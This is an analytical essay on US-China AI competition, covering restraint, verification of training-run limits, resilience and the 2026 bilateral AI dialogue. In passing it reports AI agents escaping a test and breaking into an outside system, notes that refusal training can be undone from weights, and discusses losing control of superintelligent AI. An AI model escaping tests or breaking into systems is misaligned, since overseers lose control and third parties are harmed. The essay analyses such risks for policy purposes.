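
Nobody knows how long an American company could delay without losing its lead. DeepSeek's best model in April 2026 was two or eight months behind the best American models, depending on who chose the benchmarks. A company that trusted the lower figure would think it could delay only a quarter as long as one that trusted the higher figure.

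No one seems to know how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. On a trip to Washington, Qian kept hearing that tighter export controls would put the country further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

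I think this is a flaw in how people state the policy more than in the idea itself. A government could say in advance which tests it will use and how many months' lead will trigger a slowdown. Without such a commitment, the leader will be most tempted to keep going when its lead is largest and it could most easily slow down, because a decisive advantage will then look closest.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he doesn't think "a lead" means much by itself. One country might have the best model while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. He argues that the important differences are those that change what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or recover from. On that view, the United States might need only good enough defences in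 the areas where falling behind is dangerous, which is much less than the largest possible lead.

His other objection is that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. Beijing can't tell from outside whether chip controls are meant to gain time for safety research or for a bid for dominance. The safety explanation would be easier to believe if American companies had visibly slowed down first.

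### A leader that ties its own hands

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals even if it gained a decisive advantage. They define restraint narrowly, as not using that advantage to threaten another country's survival ("trampling"). The United States would still keep the advantage. They argue that restraint would benefit the United States itself by avoiding a preventive war.

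Fearon explained that such a promise is hard to believe while power is shifting, because the stronger state can break it later. Patell and Guest add that even a sincere government may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

In their model, most of the usual ways of proving good intentions fail. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rival and lose 50 in a preventive war by that rival. If it makes a public promise and would lose only 10 in reputation by breaking it, it will break it, because it still ends up 90 ahead. Spending 30 on an expensive gesture doesn't prove good intentions either. A peaceful government would spend that much to avoid the war, but so would an aggressive one that planned to collect the 100 later, so the rival learns nothing from the gesture. Only a penalty of at least 100, imposed if the leader attacks, would change an aggressive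 government's behaviour. If AI makes the leader enormously rich, even a penalty that seems crushing today may become trivial.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and an 80% chance that it would then use it against China. The overall risk is

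0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12%.

Suppose a preventive attack were certain to work and would do China a tenth as much harm as being dominated. Beijing should then attack if the risk of domination is above 10%. If Beijing sees a 15% chance that Washington will gain a decisive lead, and an 80% chance that it would use that lead to dominate China, the risk is 12% and Beijing should attack. Measures that lowered the 80% to 50% would reduce the risk to 7.5%, and Beijing should wait. The measures wouldn't have to convince Beijing completely, and they would only have to last until China caught up.

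Some of the possible measures need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Congress could insist on being told about secret weapons that AI helped design and on being consulted before a first strike. Any such requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, so it would not have covered an attack that machines could carry out alone in an afternoon.

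Patell and Guest also discuss stronger measures, which they call speculative. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host would seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. But the United States had five times China's computing power in May 2025, so losing a third of it abroad would still have left it with more than three times as much as China. The arrangement also conflicts with the president's stated position. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country.

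Another idea is a weapon that can fire only after somebody has attacked its owner. The weapon's software would have to recognise an attack, and both sides would want to know how to fool it. A missile that disables itself over a particular country would be simpler, because it only has to detect its location.

All these guarantees are hard to extend to the next generation of AI. A promise about this year's system gives little assurance if that system can help build a successor without the same restrictions. Developers could try to make the restrictions permanent, but then they might be unable to correct a mistake in them, which is the kind of loss of control they are supposed to avoid.

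In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that a state can reassure a rival by staying vulnerable to punishment, as long as the rival believes it could inflict enough harm. China's nuclear weapons already give it some of that confidence. China would probably find US restraint more believable while its nuclear deterrent still works than if that deterrent failed, when China would need US restraint most.

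### What could inspectors count?

A limit on AI would let each side check the other's actions instead of guessing its intentions. Some American politicians want a ban. After the leaders' November summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and prohibit superintelligence. She was sharing an essay by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. An American law wouldn't bind China, though, so a ban covering both countries would need an agreement and a way to verify compliance.

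Inspectors could count chips, data centres or training runs. The three are connected, because the size of a training run is

number of chips × operations per second × time.

Suppose the two governments banned training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a company would need about 290,000 of them to exceed the limit in 100 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly 400 megawatts. A site that large is hard to hide from satellites or from the company that supplies the electricity.

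A secret training run gets easier to hide as software improves. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, after three years a company could get the same capability from about 11,000 chips drawing 15 megawatts, the size of an ordinary data centre. Algorithms for small training runs may improve more slowly. If they become only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the company would still need about 86,000 chips. Either way, the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, by renegotiating it each time or agreeing on a formula at the start.

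A limit on training runs can also be enforced only if inspectors can tell when a model is being trained. From outside, the later stages of training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, look a lot like ordinary use by paying customers. Inspectors would probably need access to the software running on the chips, and companies would worry about exposing their secrets.

Patell and Guest, drawing on 2025 studies of verification by Baker and Harack and their colleagues, say that a rival would have to be confident that the AI systems it knows about comply and that no others exist. The technology for checking compliance is young, and anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo training that makes it refuse requests, so inspectors would have to keep checking. To rule out unknown systems, they would have to track most of the large collections of chips in the country. Their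 records would be incomplete from the start, because smugglers have already moved an unknown number of chips into China.

Errors in counting computing power would matter more to China. If inspectors had missed 5% of the American total in May 2025, the missing amount would have equalled a quarter of China's total, whereas 5% of China's total would have equalled only 1% of America's. China might therefore want stricter inspections in the United States than it would accept at home.

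The governments would also have to choose what kind of limit to set. Beijing might reject a freeze, because it would keep China months behind for as long as it lasted. A common ceiling slightly above the best American models would let China draw level, perhaps within a year, but Washington would have to give up its lead. Neither option is obviously fair, though the ceiling would leave neither side with a lead to exploit.

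Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that conventional arms control can work for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and are mixed throughout the economy. A state can pass off military work as civilian, and inspections strict enough to catch it would expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Biological weapons posed a similar problem. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then ran an enormous secret programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

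One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military AI recognisable by giving it distinct hardware, watermarks that others can check, or particular safety protocols. Once each side could identify the other's military AI, they could negotiate limits on it. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for approved systems, keep non-members out of valuable markets and help with the cost of complying.

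The cartel is a sensible way to make drones and command software less mysterious. It would do less to prevent a decisive lead, because a superintelligence that a company trained for civilian research could still design weapons. The cartel would also need Chinese companies as members, but American export controls are meant to hold those companies back.

### Preparing for the worst

The developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry inspired Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy. A nuclear force that can ride out an attack doesn't have to fire at the first warning. Similarly, the United States would make its AI industry hard to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces even as those forces changed quickly. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes and leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race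 or slow it down.

The great advantage of this approach is that it needs no trust, since the follower doesn't have to agree to anything and there is nothing to inspect. In his chapter, Mueller points out that most ways of protecting an AI industry add little offensive power, so they needn't frighten a rival. He singles out the ability to trace a covert attack to its source as worth having in any case. China could take the same measures, and the world would be safer if both countries were hard to knock out than if neither were.

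But a defender pays most of the cost in advance. A company that kept one spare data centre for every two it used would pay about 50% more for the same computing power, and Mueller expects companies to resist such sacrifices if the government can't persuade them of the danger. An attacker can also target whichever weak point remains. And protection conflicts with some kinds of restraint, because they require a country to stay vulnerable enough to attack to reassure its rival.

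Resilience also doesn't stop a developer from losing control of its own AI. Against a rival, it works only if defenders can adapt about as fast as attackers improve. That is plausible if AI advances over many years, but much less so in an intelligence explosion that gives the leader five years' progress in six months. Resilience is still a good place to start, because a government can begin building it before knowing how fast AI will advance.

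Mueller also advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI while its rival feels insecure. The American government has gone against this advice by renaming all AI "super intelligence."

### What the two governments have agreed

Reuters reported in July 2026 that Washington and Beijing were planning official talks on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed the plans to American fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave nearly the opposite explanation in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He said Trump is confident that the United States is ahead, which gives him more freedom to talk. If Chan is right, the planned talks are some evidence for Amodei's view that a lead makes cooperation easier.

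The US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations on 20–23 September. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and had already held its first session. After President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Another exchange is due by the end of November.

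The American and Chinese accounts match closely, but they use different names for the dialogue. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term. China called it an AI dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The two sides also differed in ambition. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi stressed keeping AI under human control.

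The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think it was deliberate. A quick, believable explanation could stop the crisis from growing. But somebody has to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call, and in mid-November the channel was not yet working, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials still relied mainly on contacting each other directly.

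Competition continued alongside the talks. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Beijing objected to exclusive groupings. The next day the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries protested, Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

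Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" while in Shenzhen. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Chan had said before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and nothing either side announced afterwards gives much reason to disagree.

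The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. The agreement would go further than the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is hard to hold a government to a commitment it hasn't put in writing.

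Even a written commitment to keep humans in control of military decisions would be hard to verify. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make. If an officer approves each target two seconds after the software suggests it, a human is still involved in the decision, but satellite images couldn't show whether he had thought about it.
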